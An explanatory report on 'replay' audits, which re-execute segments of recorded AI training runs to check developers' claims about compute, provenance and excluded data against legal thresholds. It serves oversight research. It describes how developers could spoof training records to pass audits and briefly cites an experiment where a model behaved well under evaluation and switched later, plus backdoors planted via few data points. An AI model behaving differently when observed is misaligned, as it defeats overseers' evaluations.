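# Re-executing training runs to check AI developers' claims under domestic regulation

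## What developers claim about training, and what replay is

Companies that build large AI models publish claims about how they trained them, such as how much computation they used or which data they excluded. Replay is a proposed way to check these claims. An auditor takes the developer's record of a training run, re-executes part of the run on computers the auditor trusts, and compares the result with the record. Researchers have built prototypes, mostly for small models and short runs. As of November 2026, no regulator has reported carrying out a replay, and no law requires one.

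A developer might claim that it trained a model with less than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the single additions and multiplications that computer chips perform. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than this poses systemic risk, and gives its developer extra duties. An auditor can't confirm the claim from the finished model, even with unlimited queries. The model is a file of numbers, and its size doesn't depend on how long the developer trained it. The auditor can't work out the amount of computation from test scores either. More computation tends to produce a more capable model, which is why *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) treats total training compute as an indicator of capability. But developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same computation, through cleaner data or better algorithms, so a model with modest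 scores may have used far more computation than a better one.

In *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, Aguirre and Millet (2024) point out that competition and trial-and-error development push even well-meaning companies to under-report how much training went into a model.

### How a training run proceeds

A language model consists mostly of weights, billions of adjustable numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training begins with random weights, or with the weights of an earlier model, and changes them in many small steps. For each step the computer takes a batch, a small portion of the training data, and runs the model on it. It measures the error (the loss) and works out the gradient, which gives for every weight the direction in which a small change would raise the loss, and how steeply. Then it moves every weight a little way in the opposite direction. In the simplest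 version a weight w with gradient g becomes

w − ηg,

where the learning rate η sets the size of the step.

Developers of large models use more elaborate rules. AdamW, a common one, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its past gradients and one of their squares, and uses them to adjust the step. These averages are the optimizer state, and the next step depends on them. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, describe a system for checking companies that train models on a client's behalf. They treat a training step as a transition between states, which amounts to

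S_i = T_i(S_{i−1}, x_i).

Here x_i is the batch, T_i the update rule and S_i the complete state after step i. That state includes the weights, both averages, the position in the learning-rate schedule, the state of the random-number generator and the current place in the dataset. If a developer saves only the weights, a rerun from that point can drift from the original even though the saved weights look plausible. For an auditor's purposes, a checkpoint is therefore a saved state from which the run can resume as if nothing had interrupted it. Developers save such checkpoints anyway, since they would otherwise lose weeks of work to a hardware fault.

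Developers train large models in two phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. In post-training, the developer trains it further on smaller sets of example answers and through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a score for each one determines how the weights change. Safety training, which is meant to make a model refuse harmful requests or behave as its developer intends, mostly happens in post-training.

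Each training step takes a certain number of operations, and the total over all steps is the training compute. Shavit lists 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and 2.56 × 10^24 for Google's PaLM. He puts the speed of one Nvidia H100, an AI chip, at 10^15 operations a second. At that rate, GPT-3 would take about 3,640 chip-days, and a run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 116,000, or roughly 1,160 chips running for 100 days. Real runs take more chip-days because no cluster keeps its chips at peak speed.

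### Re-executing a piece of the run

Replay means re-executing all or part of a recorded training run and comparing the result with the record. The record, called the training transcript, consists of the code, the settings, the order of the data, the random seeds and the checkpoints. A segment is the series of steps between two consecutive checkpoints. To replay one, the auditor loads its starting checkpoint, runs the steps on the same batches in the same order, and compares the final weights with the recorded ones. In *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for verifying the training of neural networks in science, the trainer records each segment's starting checkpoint, batch indices and final weights. The checker divides the distance between the replayed and recorded final weights by the distance the weights moved over the segment, so a given gap counts for more when the weights moved little.

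Replaying a training run in segments addresses two practical objections to repeating the whole run. A full rerun would take as much computation as the original, and it would probably not reproduce the same weights, because small numerical differences accumulate over many thousands of steps. Aguirre and Millet conclude from this that retraining cannot validate a document about a model's origin, and they propose security chips that certify the inputs and outputs of training as it happens. Their objection applies most strongly to a rerun from scratch. A segment starts from a recorded state, so the differences have little time to grow. Small differences can still occur in an honest rerun, because two devices may add the same numbers in a different order. *OVIG* (2026), another replay scheme, allows for this. An auditor therefore needs a tolerance, which is the largest numerical difference that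 still counts as honest. With strictly controlled software, the difference can be zero. Xia and colleagues reproduced 2,100 steps bit for bit on models of 7 to 14 billion weights, but they used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. This is a much smaller task than pre-training a frontier model on thousands of chips.

The idea comes from Proof-of-Learning, a protocol that Jia and colleagues published in 2021, in which a trainer saves intermediate states so that others can recompute the steps between them. Other researchers have since found attacks on it. In 2023, Shavit applied the idea to government rules on large training runs. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) still listed proof of learning as an open problem, alongside verifying training data and computing workloads. Interest has grown since then. In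 May 2026, more than 100 researchers and engineers attended the *AViD Workshop 2026* to discuss how to produce evidence about AI systems from training through to deployment.

### Developer, auditor, regulator

A replay under domestic regulation involves a developer, who trains the model and holds the transcript, and an auditor, who re-executes the training. The regulator decides which claims need checking and can punish a false one. It may act as auditor itself or rely on an accredited firm. Shavit combines auditor and regulator into a single "Verifier" and assumes that the developer is a covert adversary, a party that will break a rule only if it can still appear compliant. Xia and colleagues consider a client who pays a provider to train a model and wants to know that the provider did the work. The same mechanics apply under regulation, but regulation adds a secrecy problem, because the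 client supplied the data and settings, whereas a regulated developer has to show an outsider things it has never shown anyone.

Lawmakers are only now beginning to address who may act as an auditor. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reports that California has passed a bill, SB 813, to certify independent AI verifiers by 2028. She also notes that when METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI company Hugging Face, it used credits that OpenAI paid for. Replay requires computing power, so an auditor without its own supply would depend on the developer in the same way.

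### Four kinds of claim

Claims about compute, such as OpenAI's figure for GPT-3, are the simplest to state. To check one, an auditor has to confirm that the recorded steps took place and that no others did.

A claim about model provenance is a claim about which training run produced the weights and which earlier model, if any, they started from. In July 2025 Huawei's research laboratory denied that it had built its Pangu Pro MoE model by further training a model from Alibaba, after a paper posted online reported an unusual resemblance between the two sets of weights. Anyone could examine the finished weights of both models, but this did not settle the dispute.

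A data exclusion claim is a statement that specified material was not used in training. When OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it said that it had filtered certain harmful material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects out of the pre-training data. That claim is specific enough that it could be false, but much of what developers publish is too vague to be false. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), supervised ten large developers and objected to vague wording. TLT's *ICO Secures Data Protection Improvements From Leading AI Developers* (2026) gives the example "training data may incidentally include personal data". No audit could show that sentence to be false, because it is true whether or not the dataset contains personal data. Some developers may have been unable to be more specific. According to National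 Law Review's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Compliance of Generative AI Foundation Model*, the ICO found that many developers do not sufficiently understand whether their datasets contain personal data.

OpenAI also said that it used deliberative alignment during gpt-oss's post-training to teach the models to refuse unsafe requests. This method trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. A tester can check whether the models refuse, but can't tell from the refusals what caused them or how robust they are. Aguirre and Millet cite an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers trained a model to behave well under evaluation and switch to unwanted behaviour later.

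Replay could also check other properties of a training run. Shavit mentions the share of steps that used reinforcement learning, and rules that combine several conditions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) makes the broader claim that partial re-running can verify practically all properties of a training run, because the operator hands over the whole transcript. This applies only to the run in the transcript, and re-executing that run will not reveal a second one that the developer did not declare.

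### How little outsiders can check at present

In *From Claim to Check*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Chaudhury tested whether the information released alongside developers' claims was enough to validate them. He took 61 claims from 16 public artifacts by 12 model creators and scored them on his own six-field reproducibility rubric. Only 21% (about 13 claims) were directly verifiable. Most of the others failed because the wording was ambiguous, the developer had not fully specified the test protocol, or outsiders had no access to the setting in which the developer had run the evaluation.

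This was a proof of concept on a small sample, and the claims concerned performance, safety and reliability in general, so 21% is not a rate for claims about training. The rate for those is probably lower, since leading commercial developers do not publish full training transcripts. Replay would help with only some of these failures, because it gives an auditor access but cannot clarify an ambiguous claim.

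Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance*, a larger study, applied a less strict test to 412 claims from 68 model cards (the short fact sheets that accompany a released model) and 24 reports from HELM, a public benchmarking project. It rated 38.1% of the claims well supported, with an uncertainty range of 33.5% to 42.8%, and 20.1% unsubstantiated. Safety claims had the worst ratings, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated. A claim can be well supported on paper without being proven, so even the 38.1% figure overstates how many claims have been proven.

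### What other audits reach, and how much access replay needs

Some claims can be checked without replay. Epoch AI, a research institute, tests finished models on a set of hard science questions and compares the results with the scores that developers reported. Behavioural evaluation like this works because the claim is about what the model does now, which evaluators can test directly.

Reading documents is cheaper still and goes further back in time, but it relies on the developer's word. California and the EU require summaries of training data (Orr 2026, *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*), but someone still has to establish that the summaries are true. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) finds that privacy and consumer protection agencies probably lack the expertise to do this, and that serious technical barriers remain to checking such disclosures through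 access to the model. Document audits of other subjects have a similar limit. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) scores what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI disclose about how well outsiders can follow their models' written reasoning, and recommends repeating the exercise with evaluators inside the companies or with an independent verification body.

Interviews with staff can reveal information that isn't in any file, such as why a team dropped a dataset or whether anyone ran an unrecorded experiment. This makes them useful for detecting undeclared training, which replay is weak at detecting. But interviews produce testimony, and few employees see all of a large run.

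Replay gives a regulator evidence about the procedure a developer followed, but not about whether that procedure was a good one. Xia and colleagues exclude harmful data that the trainer has openly recorded from the scope of their system, so a developer who declares poisoned data and trains on it exactly as declared will pass. In *Don't Trust the Process*, Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) worry about this sort of gap more generally, arguing that technical verification can leave loopholes for dishonest developers and create unearned trust.

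Replay also requires far more access than the alternatives. *Auditing AI*, by Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues, distinguishes four things an auditor might see: the training data, the training procedure, the untrained model (its architecture, before any learning) and the trained model. Access to the trained model can be black-box, where the auditor sends inputs and reads outputs, or full, with the weights included. For most purposes they favour the trained model, because only it lets an auditor tell how the system behaves. An auditor with all four could recreate the entire system, which they note developers would like to avoid.

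Replay needs all four, at least for the segments in question, as well as the intermediate checkpoints. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that outsiders need deep and secure access of this general kind because they otherwise lack reliable ways to judge whether developers' safety and security claims are accurate. A paying client can write such access into a contract, but a regulator needs a statute that provides for it.

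## How a replay audit works, and what a pass shows

Even when a statute grants an auditor access, the developer could edit the transcript after learning which segments the auditor will check. Replay schemes prevent this by requiring the developer to commit to the whole record before anyone chooses what to replay. Xia and colleagues divide the audit into five phases and have run them on a language model with 7 billion weights.

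### The procedure

Before training starts, the parties fix the specification, which names the starting model, the settings and the dataset, and they publish a hash of it, called a commitment. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, often 256 bits long, that serves as a fingerprint. Changing a single character of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. A developer can therefore publish the hash of a secret file today and show the file to an auditor next year, who can confirm that it is the same file.

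If a dataset of a million documents had only a single hash, checking one document would mean hashing all of them again. A Merkle tree avoids this. The developer hashes each document, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until only one hash, the root, remains. To prove that a document belongs to the dataset, the developer supplies the neighbouring hashes on the path from that document to the root, which number 20 for a million documents.

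A client who pays for training can write the specification, but a regulated developer writes its own and rarely knows the final settings until it has experimented. *SciCheck* lets the trainer experiment freely and register a full specification only for a run that it wants verified. A public ledger records every registered attempt and its verdict, but nothing about the experiments. A regulator that also cared about the experiments would have to demand records of them.

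During training, the developer writes a record for every step. In Xia and colleagues' system, each record contains hashes of the training state before and after the step, a hash of the batch, and the reported loss, learning rate and size of the weight update. It also contains the hash of the previous record, so altering one record would change all the later ones. The developer adds a random number to each record before hashing it, which stops outsiders from guessing the contents by trying likely values.

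The developer also saves a checkpoint every few steps. To resume the run, the checkpoint must include the optimizer state and the position in the data as well as the weights, because the next step depends on all three. The position is easy to lose because developers usually join documents end to end and cut the result into pieces of equal length, so a checkpoint can fall in the middle of a document. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) describe a small language model that they trained so that outsiders could replay any step. Their checkpoints include the number of documents used from each source, the state of the random-number generator that picks the next source, and the leftover text not yet used in training.

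When training ends, the developer seals the transcript by publishing the last hash in the chain, a Merkle root over all the step records, and the hash of the final weights. The auditor acknowledges the seal at a recorded time. From then on, the developer can't change a record without changing the root. The seal doesn't show that the records are true, because the developer could have sealed false ones.

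The auditor draws the challenge only after the seal. Xia and colleagues' design takes its randomness from drand, a public service that publishes unpredictable numbers at regular intervals. The auditor combines the first number published after the seal with the last hash in the chain to select the steps. This works only if the developer can't prepare several seals and submit whichever one gives a convenient sample, so the rules for choosing the random number have to be fixed beforehand. *OVIG* follows the same order. The trainer commits to the start and end states of all intervals, then reveals only those that the auditor samples.

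To check a step, the auditor asks for the nearest earlier checkpoint, the batches and the records, and confirms that their hashes match the seal. The auditor then loads the checkpoint, runs the training forward to the chosen step, and compares every resulting state and reported figure with the record. With a checkpoint every five steps, an auditor who drew step 34 would start from the state after step 30 and run four steps. A missing file counts as a failure by the developer, but if the auditor's computer breaks down, the result is inconclusive.

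Xia and colleagues tested the procedure by training Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, for 100 steps. They planted three violations: a false loss at step 19, a false update size at step 35 and a skipped update at step 51. The challenge drew ten steps to check. The auditing program accepted seven, then rejected step 35 and stopped, because the recorded update size was zero but the replay produced about 0.085. By then it had replayed 34 steps, counting repeats, in about 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the training. It also rejected steps 19 and 51 in separate tests aimed at them.

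The prototype simplified the design by drawing its random numbers locally instead of from drand, and by checking the hashes and positions of the batches without proving that they belonged to a committed dataset. A single random draw also can't establish how often such an audit would catch a cheat.

### The chance of catching a false step

Suppose a run has N steps, k of which would fail replay, and the auditor draws s different steps at random. There are C(N, s) possible draws, where C(N, s) is the number of ways to choose s items from N. C(N − k, s) of them miss every false step. The chance of detection is therefore

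P = 1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s).

Xia and colleagues calculate an auditor's chance of catching at least one false step when checking a sample of ten from a 200-step run. The chance is 5.00% if the run contains one false step, 22.83% if it contains five and 40.85% if it contains ten.

Random sampling is much better at catching large-scale fabrication than small-scale fabrication. If a fraction f of the run is false, the probability that s random draws all miss the false part is about (1 − f)^s, regardless of the run's length. An auditor needs 29 draws for a 95% chance of catching a run that is 10% false, and 299 draws for one that is 1% false.

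*SciCheck* tested this prediction on small neural networks of 100,000 to 500,000 weights. The simulated cheat stopped training partway through the run and kept submitting its last real checkpoint as if training had continued. The verifier replayed ten segments. When 10% of the run was fake, between 31% and 49% of the cheats passed, compared with the formula's predicted maximum of 35%. When 30% was fake, 2% to 4% passed, and when half was fake, none did.

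A developer who tampers with only one segment will usually escape detection. In the same experiments, the chance of drawing any particular segment was between 1.5% and 12%. A small change can still matter because a few data points are enough to plant a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes how a model behaves), as Donaghy and colleagues point out. Only the tampered step fails replay, even though it affects all the later weights. If a developer tampers with step 51 and trains honestly afterwards, an auditor who starts from a later checkpoint loads the altered weights and finds that every step from there on is correct.

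A developer could exploit this to hide where a model came from, by joining the first half of one honest record to the second half of another. Every segment would then replay correctly except the one containing the join. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a study of how states could check each other's AI development, recommends running tests that take little compute on every segment. An auditor can measure the distance between each pair of consecutive checkpoints. Two separately trained models usually have very different weights, so the join shows up as an abrupt jump. The auditor can also test each checkpoint on the data it was supposedly just trained on, because models fit recent training data best. Both tests come from a protocol by Choi and colleagues, and neither requires the auditor to repeat any training.

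Comparing hashes takes even less compute. *SciCheck* doesn't check that its segments form one continuous run or that the run ends in the submitted model, so a trainer could commit the record of one run and hand over the model from another. *SciCheck* notes that matching the hash at the end of each segment to the hash at the start of the next would close this gap. *Training Witnesses* (2026) includes a similar check, which searches the record for a digest of the final weights.

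These tests find segments that don't look like ordinary training. They would probably miss a developer who slipped a few undeclared examples into one segment, since the weights would move a normal distance and all the hashes would connect. An auditor can catch that reliably only by replaying the segment. Donaghy and colleagues propose covering the whole run by having many independent auditors each replay some of the steps, which they can do because they have published the model, the data and the code. A company that wants to keep its data secret couldn't give it to many volunteers, so a regulator would have to pay for full coverage or accept that some small violations will go undetected.

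### Choosing the sample with training statistics

An auditor could learn more from each replay by favoring steps that seem unusual. Xia and colleagues rank the steps by their reported changes in loss and update sizes, then draw about 80% of the sample from the most unusual 15% of steps and the rest from the other steps. In 200-step runs of the 7-billion-weight model, the most unusual 15% included 9 of the 15 steps at which they had quadrupled the learning rate, but only 1 of the 15 at which they had skipped an update.

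They measured the effect on audit time with a smaller model of 1.5 billion weights. Because they had planted the violations, they could calculate how many steps each method had to draw to have at least a 90% chance of selecting a false step. They then timed audits of those sizes on an honest 100-step record.

| Planted violation | Steps drawn, uniform sampling | Steps drawn, guided sampling | Median audit time, uniform | Median audit time, guided | Change |
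|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate quadrupled at 5 steps | 37 | 12 | 265 s | 135 s | −49% |
| Learning rate quadrupled at 10 steps | 20 | 6 | 189 s | 63 s | −67% |
| Update skipped at 5 steps | 37 | 46 | 265 s | 365 s | +38% |

These savings are roughly the most a real auditor could expect, because it doesn't know how many steps are false or whether they will look unusual, and so can't choose the sample size this way. The developer also reports the statistics that guide the sampling, so it can falsify them. When Xia and colleagues replaced the figures at the false steps of a 200-step run with smoothed ones, guided sampling needed 92 draws, compared with 74 for uniform sampling. Replaying one of those steps would expose the false figures, but the smoothing makes the auditor less likely to choose it. Guided sampling is useful against mistakes and careless cheating, but uniform sampling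 is better if the auditor expects careful cheating.

*SciCheck* tests whether statistics could catch cheating without any replay. Its verifier trains a reference model with the same settings and compares the two runs' gradients. This works against some attacks. If a cheating developer reverses the sign of a fraction s of the gradient's entries, a measure of how consistently the gradient points in one direction falls to about (1 − 2s)² of its normal value, so reversing 30% of them leaves 16%. But when the developer stopped training and filled the record with slightly altered copies of its own earlier statistics, the detectors did little better than guessing, and gave a fabricated run a higher suspicion score than an honest one at most 56% of the time.

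With statistics and replay combined, *SciCheck* scored between 0.91 and 0.98 on F1, a measure that combines the share of cheats caught with the share of accusations that were correct (1 is perfect). It rejected between 0% and 4.4% of honest runs. Replay alone did about as well and took less than 1.5 seconds per submission. The whole verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as retraining the model, mostly because of the reference run. No regulator could afford a reference run for a frontier model, so replay is the part of this design that regulators could use. The experiments didn't test cheats who design their records specifically to pass replay.

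### Why an honest rerun can differ from the record

Computers store the numbers used in training with limited precision and round the result of nearly every operation, so the order of addition can change the sum. If a computer kept only three digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 would give 1.00, and adding another 0.004 would give 1.00 again. Adding the two small numbers first would give 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 would give 1.01. An AI chip splits a long sum among thousands of parallel lanes, and different chips combine the parts in different orders.

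An auditor can accept small differences by setting a tolerance. The verifier in *SciCheck* replays segments of its own reference run and normally sets the tolerance at ten times the largest error it finds. It measures errors relative to how far the weights moved, so an error of 1 is as large as the whole movement. For the image-recognition networks, the resulting tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. In one case, a segment passed with an error of 0.58 against a tolerance of 0.65, although a cheat had computed only 35 of its 50 steps.

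A wide tolerance also lets a developer shift the weights slightly in every segment, and these shifts can add up to a large change. Xia and colleagues therefore require the replay to match the record bit for bit. They reproduced 2,100 steps this way, 900 each from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and 300 from Qwen2.5-14B. However, these replays used the same type of chip and the same software as the original training. Making the training repeatable changed the two smaller models' accuracy at predicting the next piece of text by at most 0.011 percentage points compared with ordinary training.

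Donaghy and colleagues distinguish between determinism, which means getting the same result every time on the same machine, and reproducibility, which means getting it on different hardware too. Reproducibility is much harder. One chip may multiply and add in a single operation that rounds once, while another rounds twice. Apple's graphics chips treat extremely small numbers as zero, while Nvidia's keep them by default. The same random seed also produces different numbers on different chips. The team wrote a software library that forces every chip to follow one convention for each of these. They also made the order of the data independent of the number of chips, so one machine can process a batch that the original cluster divided among 48.

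The resulting model has 1.61 billion weights, and its training took 80,957 steps on 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Engineering problems interrupted the run several times. Each time, the team resumed from a saved checkpoint and used hashes to confirm that the repeated steps matched the earlier ones. This is stronger evidence than the short fine-tuning experiments that pre-training can be replayed exactly, although frontier developers train far larger models on thousands of chips.

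### The price of exact replay

Ordinary training software lets chips add numbers in whatever order is fastest, so forcing a fixed order slows them down. Xia and colleagues measured the slowdown for a model with 7 billion weights. A training step took 13.4% longer with texts of 512 tokens, 25.9% longer with 1,024 tokens and 49.9% longer with 2,048. Hashing the states and saving the records accounted for less than one percentage point of the slowdown.

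Much of the extra time comes from attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the others. In January, *DASH* (2026) reported that deterministic gradient calculation in FlashAttention-3, a widely used attention program, can lower throughput by up to 37.9%. Its scheduling method made this calculation up to 1.28 times as fast. By September, *FoldAttention* (2026) had reported a whole training step within 0.5% of the speed of ordinary software, for a model with about 1 billion weights. Three separate runs of 2,000 steps also produced identical weights.

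Reinforcement learning is harder to replay because the model generates answers during training, and the auditor has to reproduce those too. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), an early method for making a model's answers exactly repeatable reduced throughput by about 61.5%. Other engineers lowered the loss to about 34% and extended the approach to fully reproducible reinforcement learning. A developer with the right software may soon lose very little throughput by making training deterministic on its own type of chip, but none of these measurements comes from a frontier training run.

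Training that is reproducible across different chips still looks slow. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight per token, or about 4 × 10^21 operations for the run by Donaghy and colleagues. Their 48 H100 chips could do this in less than a day at peak speed, but the training took 27.8 days. Reproducibility doesn't explain the whole gap, because no cluster runs at peak speed and the team had other engineering difficulties. Still, a regulator that can obtain the developer's type of chip has good reason to use it and settle for determinism.

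### False records that pass replay

Proof-of-Learning, the 2021 protocol that later replay schemes build on, had the verifier concentrate on the steps with the largest weight updates. Later researchers showed that a cheat could construct a record that passed this check with less work than honest training takes. In general terms, a cheat who already has the final weights invents a series of intermediate checkpoints leading up to them, then looks for data, or a starting point, that makes each short stretch appear to follow from the one before. The result is a spoofed transcript, a false record that passes replay.

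Requiring the rerun to reproduce the recorded weights exactly makes cheating harder, because a developer can no longer hide small errors within a tolerance, but it doesn't prevent cheating. Baker and colleagues describe a developer who submits "training" code that reads precomputed weights from the data file and writes them into the model. An auditor who runs this code will get exactly the recorded weights, although no learning took place.

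Baker and colleagues describe two properties of a training record that an auditor needs to establish. A record is faithful if running the declared training produces the declared result. It is unique if nobody could feasibly have produced such a record without carrying out that training. Replay tests only faithfulness. A regulator usually needs uniqueness as well, because it wants to know what the developer actually did.

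To establish uniqueness, the auditor has to limit what a developer can put in the record. The auditor can require starting weights and a data order that it can verify are random. This defeats any attack that depends on a carefully arranged sequence of data. Random ordering doesn't fully work for reinforcement learning, where the model produces new data as it trains, so the data can't be shuffled in advance. Baker and colleagues suggest checking that this data was not generated in a way that would help an attack.

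The auditor can also restrict the code. In the form that Baker and colleagues propose, every step has to follow the pattern

W_{i+1} = W_i + u(g_1, …, g_i),

where W_i stands for the weights before the update, g_i for the gradient of the loss on the current batch, and u for a simple rule that turns the gradients so far into an update. The auditor runs each part of the code separately and can recompute the gradient with its own software. The developer then can't simply overwrite the weights with stored values, and would have to disguise the deception as a genuine gradient calculation.

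The auditor can also make a run harder to fake by supplying a new random number every week, which the developer must use to set the order of the following week's data. The developer then can't produce that week's checkpoints in advance. A developer with a secret model could still try to steer the declared run towards it, but only while the run was under way and without knowing the next number. If the auditor can also account for most of the developer's computing power, the developer has little left for building a false record.

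Baker and colleagues acknowledge that these defences rest on rules of thumb and have had only limited testing, and that nobody knows which combination is sufficient. A pass therefore shows that the sampled parts of the record are consistent with the training they describe, and it puts a probability on finding larger inconsistencies elsewhere, but it does not show that the developer trained the model as declared. Xia and colleagues likewise say that a successful audit under their own system does not establish whether the entire training history is correct, how much computing the provider used, or how good the final model is.

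If a replay must match the developer's record exactly, a mismatch is strong evidence that something in the record is wrong, provided the auditor has the right chips and software and the two sides have tested the setup on honest runs. The mismatch doesn't show whether the developer lied or made a mistake. If the audit accepts differences within a set tolerance, some honest developers will still fail. About 3% of the honest image-recognition runs in *SciCheck* failed the replay check, which would be a high rate for an audit that can lead to a fine.

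### Computing and storage

Replaying a given fraction of a training run takes roughly that fraction of the run's computation. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 116,000 chip-days on H100s at peak speed, so replaying 1% of it would take about 1,160 chip-days. The fraction needed depends heavily on how often the developer saves checkpoints. For example, a developer might fake one continuous block of 1,000 steps in a run of 100,000. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, the run has 1,000 segments, ten of them false. The detection formula implies that the auditor must replay about 260 segments, or 26% of the run, for a 95% chance of hitting at least one false segment. With a checkpoint every ten steps, the run has 10,000 segments, 100 of them false, and the auditor needs to replay only about 295, or 3% of the run.

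More frequent checkpoints take more storage. Donaghy and colleagues store each weight in 2 bytes and each of its two running averages in 4, for a total of 10 bytes per weight. Many developers also keep a more precise 4-byte copy of each weight, which makes the total 12 bytes, or 14 if they save the 2-byte version as well. At 12 to 14 bytes per weight, one checkpoint of a model with one trillion weights takes up 12 to 14 terabytes. Saving one every 100 steps over 100,000 steps would fill 12 to 14 petabytes (thousands of terabytes), and saving one every ten steps would fill 120 to 140. Xia and colleagues needed only 61 megabytes for each checkpoint when fine-tuning a 7-billion-weight model, but that figure can't be used to estimate storage for full training, because they used LoRA, which left the original weights unchanged.

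The size of a checkpoint also sets a minimum for the auditor's equipment, even if the auditor replays only a very small sample of the run. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so an auditor would need at least 150 of them just to hold the training state of a trillion-weight model, unless it kept part of the state in slower memory.

*SciCheck* cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17 by dividing the run into epochs, or passes through the dataset. After each epoch, the trainer publishes a Merkle root, the verifier selects some segments to check, and the trainer deletes the checkpoints for the rest. But if the verifier can select only a fixed number of segments and has used them all, the trainer knows that nobody will check the remainder of the run. The paper suggests giving every segment the same independent chance of selection, so that earlier selections reveal nothing about later ones. For language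 models, the verifier would also have to use intervals shorter than an epoch, since pre-training may not complete even one pass through the data. A regulator may also want to investigate a model a year after its release, when the deleted checkpoints would no longer be available.

Exact replay also lets the developer save space by storing fewer full checkpoints. If the developer hashes the training state every ten steps but keeps a full checkpoint only every 100, it can recreate any missing state by re-running up to 90 steps, and the auditor can check the result against the hash. The developer does this extra computing only for the segments that the auditor selects. AFTUNE, an earlier auditing system that Xia and colleagues discuss, also reconstructs states from sparse checkpoints.

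The slowdown during training may be the largest burden. Xia and colleagues measured a 13.4% slowdown in one benchmark of a 7-billion-weight model, with texts of 512 tokens. At that rate, determinism would add about 15,500 chip-days to a run of 116,000, while replaying 3% of the run would take about 3,500. If the 0.5% slowdown in *FoldAttention* held at that scale, determinism would add only about 580. The developer would have to accept the slowdown on every run that might face an audit, including those that nobody ends up checking.

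## Checking declared training compute against legal thresholds

### The thresholds and what they trigger

The threshold of 10^25 FLOP in Article 51 of the EU's AI Act is meant to identify general-purpose AI models as capable as the most advanced ones. The developer of a model above the threshold must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

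Article 52 gives the developer two weeks to notify the European Commission once the model has crossed the threshold or the developer knows that it will. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) don't bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. It expects a developer to estimate total training compute before the main pre-training run, since the developer has to reserve the chips in advance, and to keep monitoring the total if the estimate falls below the threshold. In the notification, the developer gives the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explains the method. A developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute, but it bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue in the meantime. If it fails to notify, the Commission can classify the model as posing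 systemic risk and fine the developer.

The US states of California, New York and Illinois set the threshold ten times higher. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, all three define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and require its developer to publish transparency reports and report safety incidents. California and Illinois impose further duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. In Illinois, these include a yearly independent audit, starting in 2028.

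A developer has the most to gain from understating its training compute when the true figure is slightly above a threshold, because a small understatement then lets it avoid a whole set of duties.

### What counts as training compute

The AI Act refers to the "cumulative" amount of computation, which the European Commission interprets broadly. In its view, developers should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including everything that directly updates the weights. The main exceptions concern other models, research and data that anyone can obtain.

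| Activity | Counts towards 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and post-training that update the weights | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data (training material produced by a model) that is not publicly accessible | Yes, including discarded samples |
| Training other models whose weights go into this one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a larger model whose outputs then teach this one (distillation) | No |
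| Training a reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning | No |
| Evaluations, exploratory research and failed experiments | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

The rule on discarded samples can greatly increase the compute a developer must count. If a developer generates 100 answers and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the ten.

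Compute used after release also counts toward the threshold. The Commission treats everything the developer does to a model after the main pre-training run starts as part of the same model's lifecycle, so a model released at 9 × 10^24 FLOP could cross the threshold a year later through further training.

A company that modifies another company's model becomes responsible for the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so another company would have to use more than about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP to modify it before becoming responsible. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the limit becomes a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that most fine-tuning will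 fall below this limit, and that a company above it only has to document its own changes and new data.

These details may change. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) dates the guidelines to 18 July 2026, exactly a year after the date on the Commission's document. The later date is probably a mistake, but it could refer to a revision.

### Two ways to estimate compute

A developer can estimate its training compute from the hardware it used:

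C = N × L × H × U.

N is the number of chips, L is the time they ran in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed in operations per second, and U is the utilisation, the average share of peak speed the chips achieved. In a European Commission example, a language model took 370,000 hours of H100 time. At a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and an assumed utilisation of 50%, this comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

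The developer can also work from the model itself:

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

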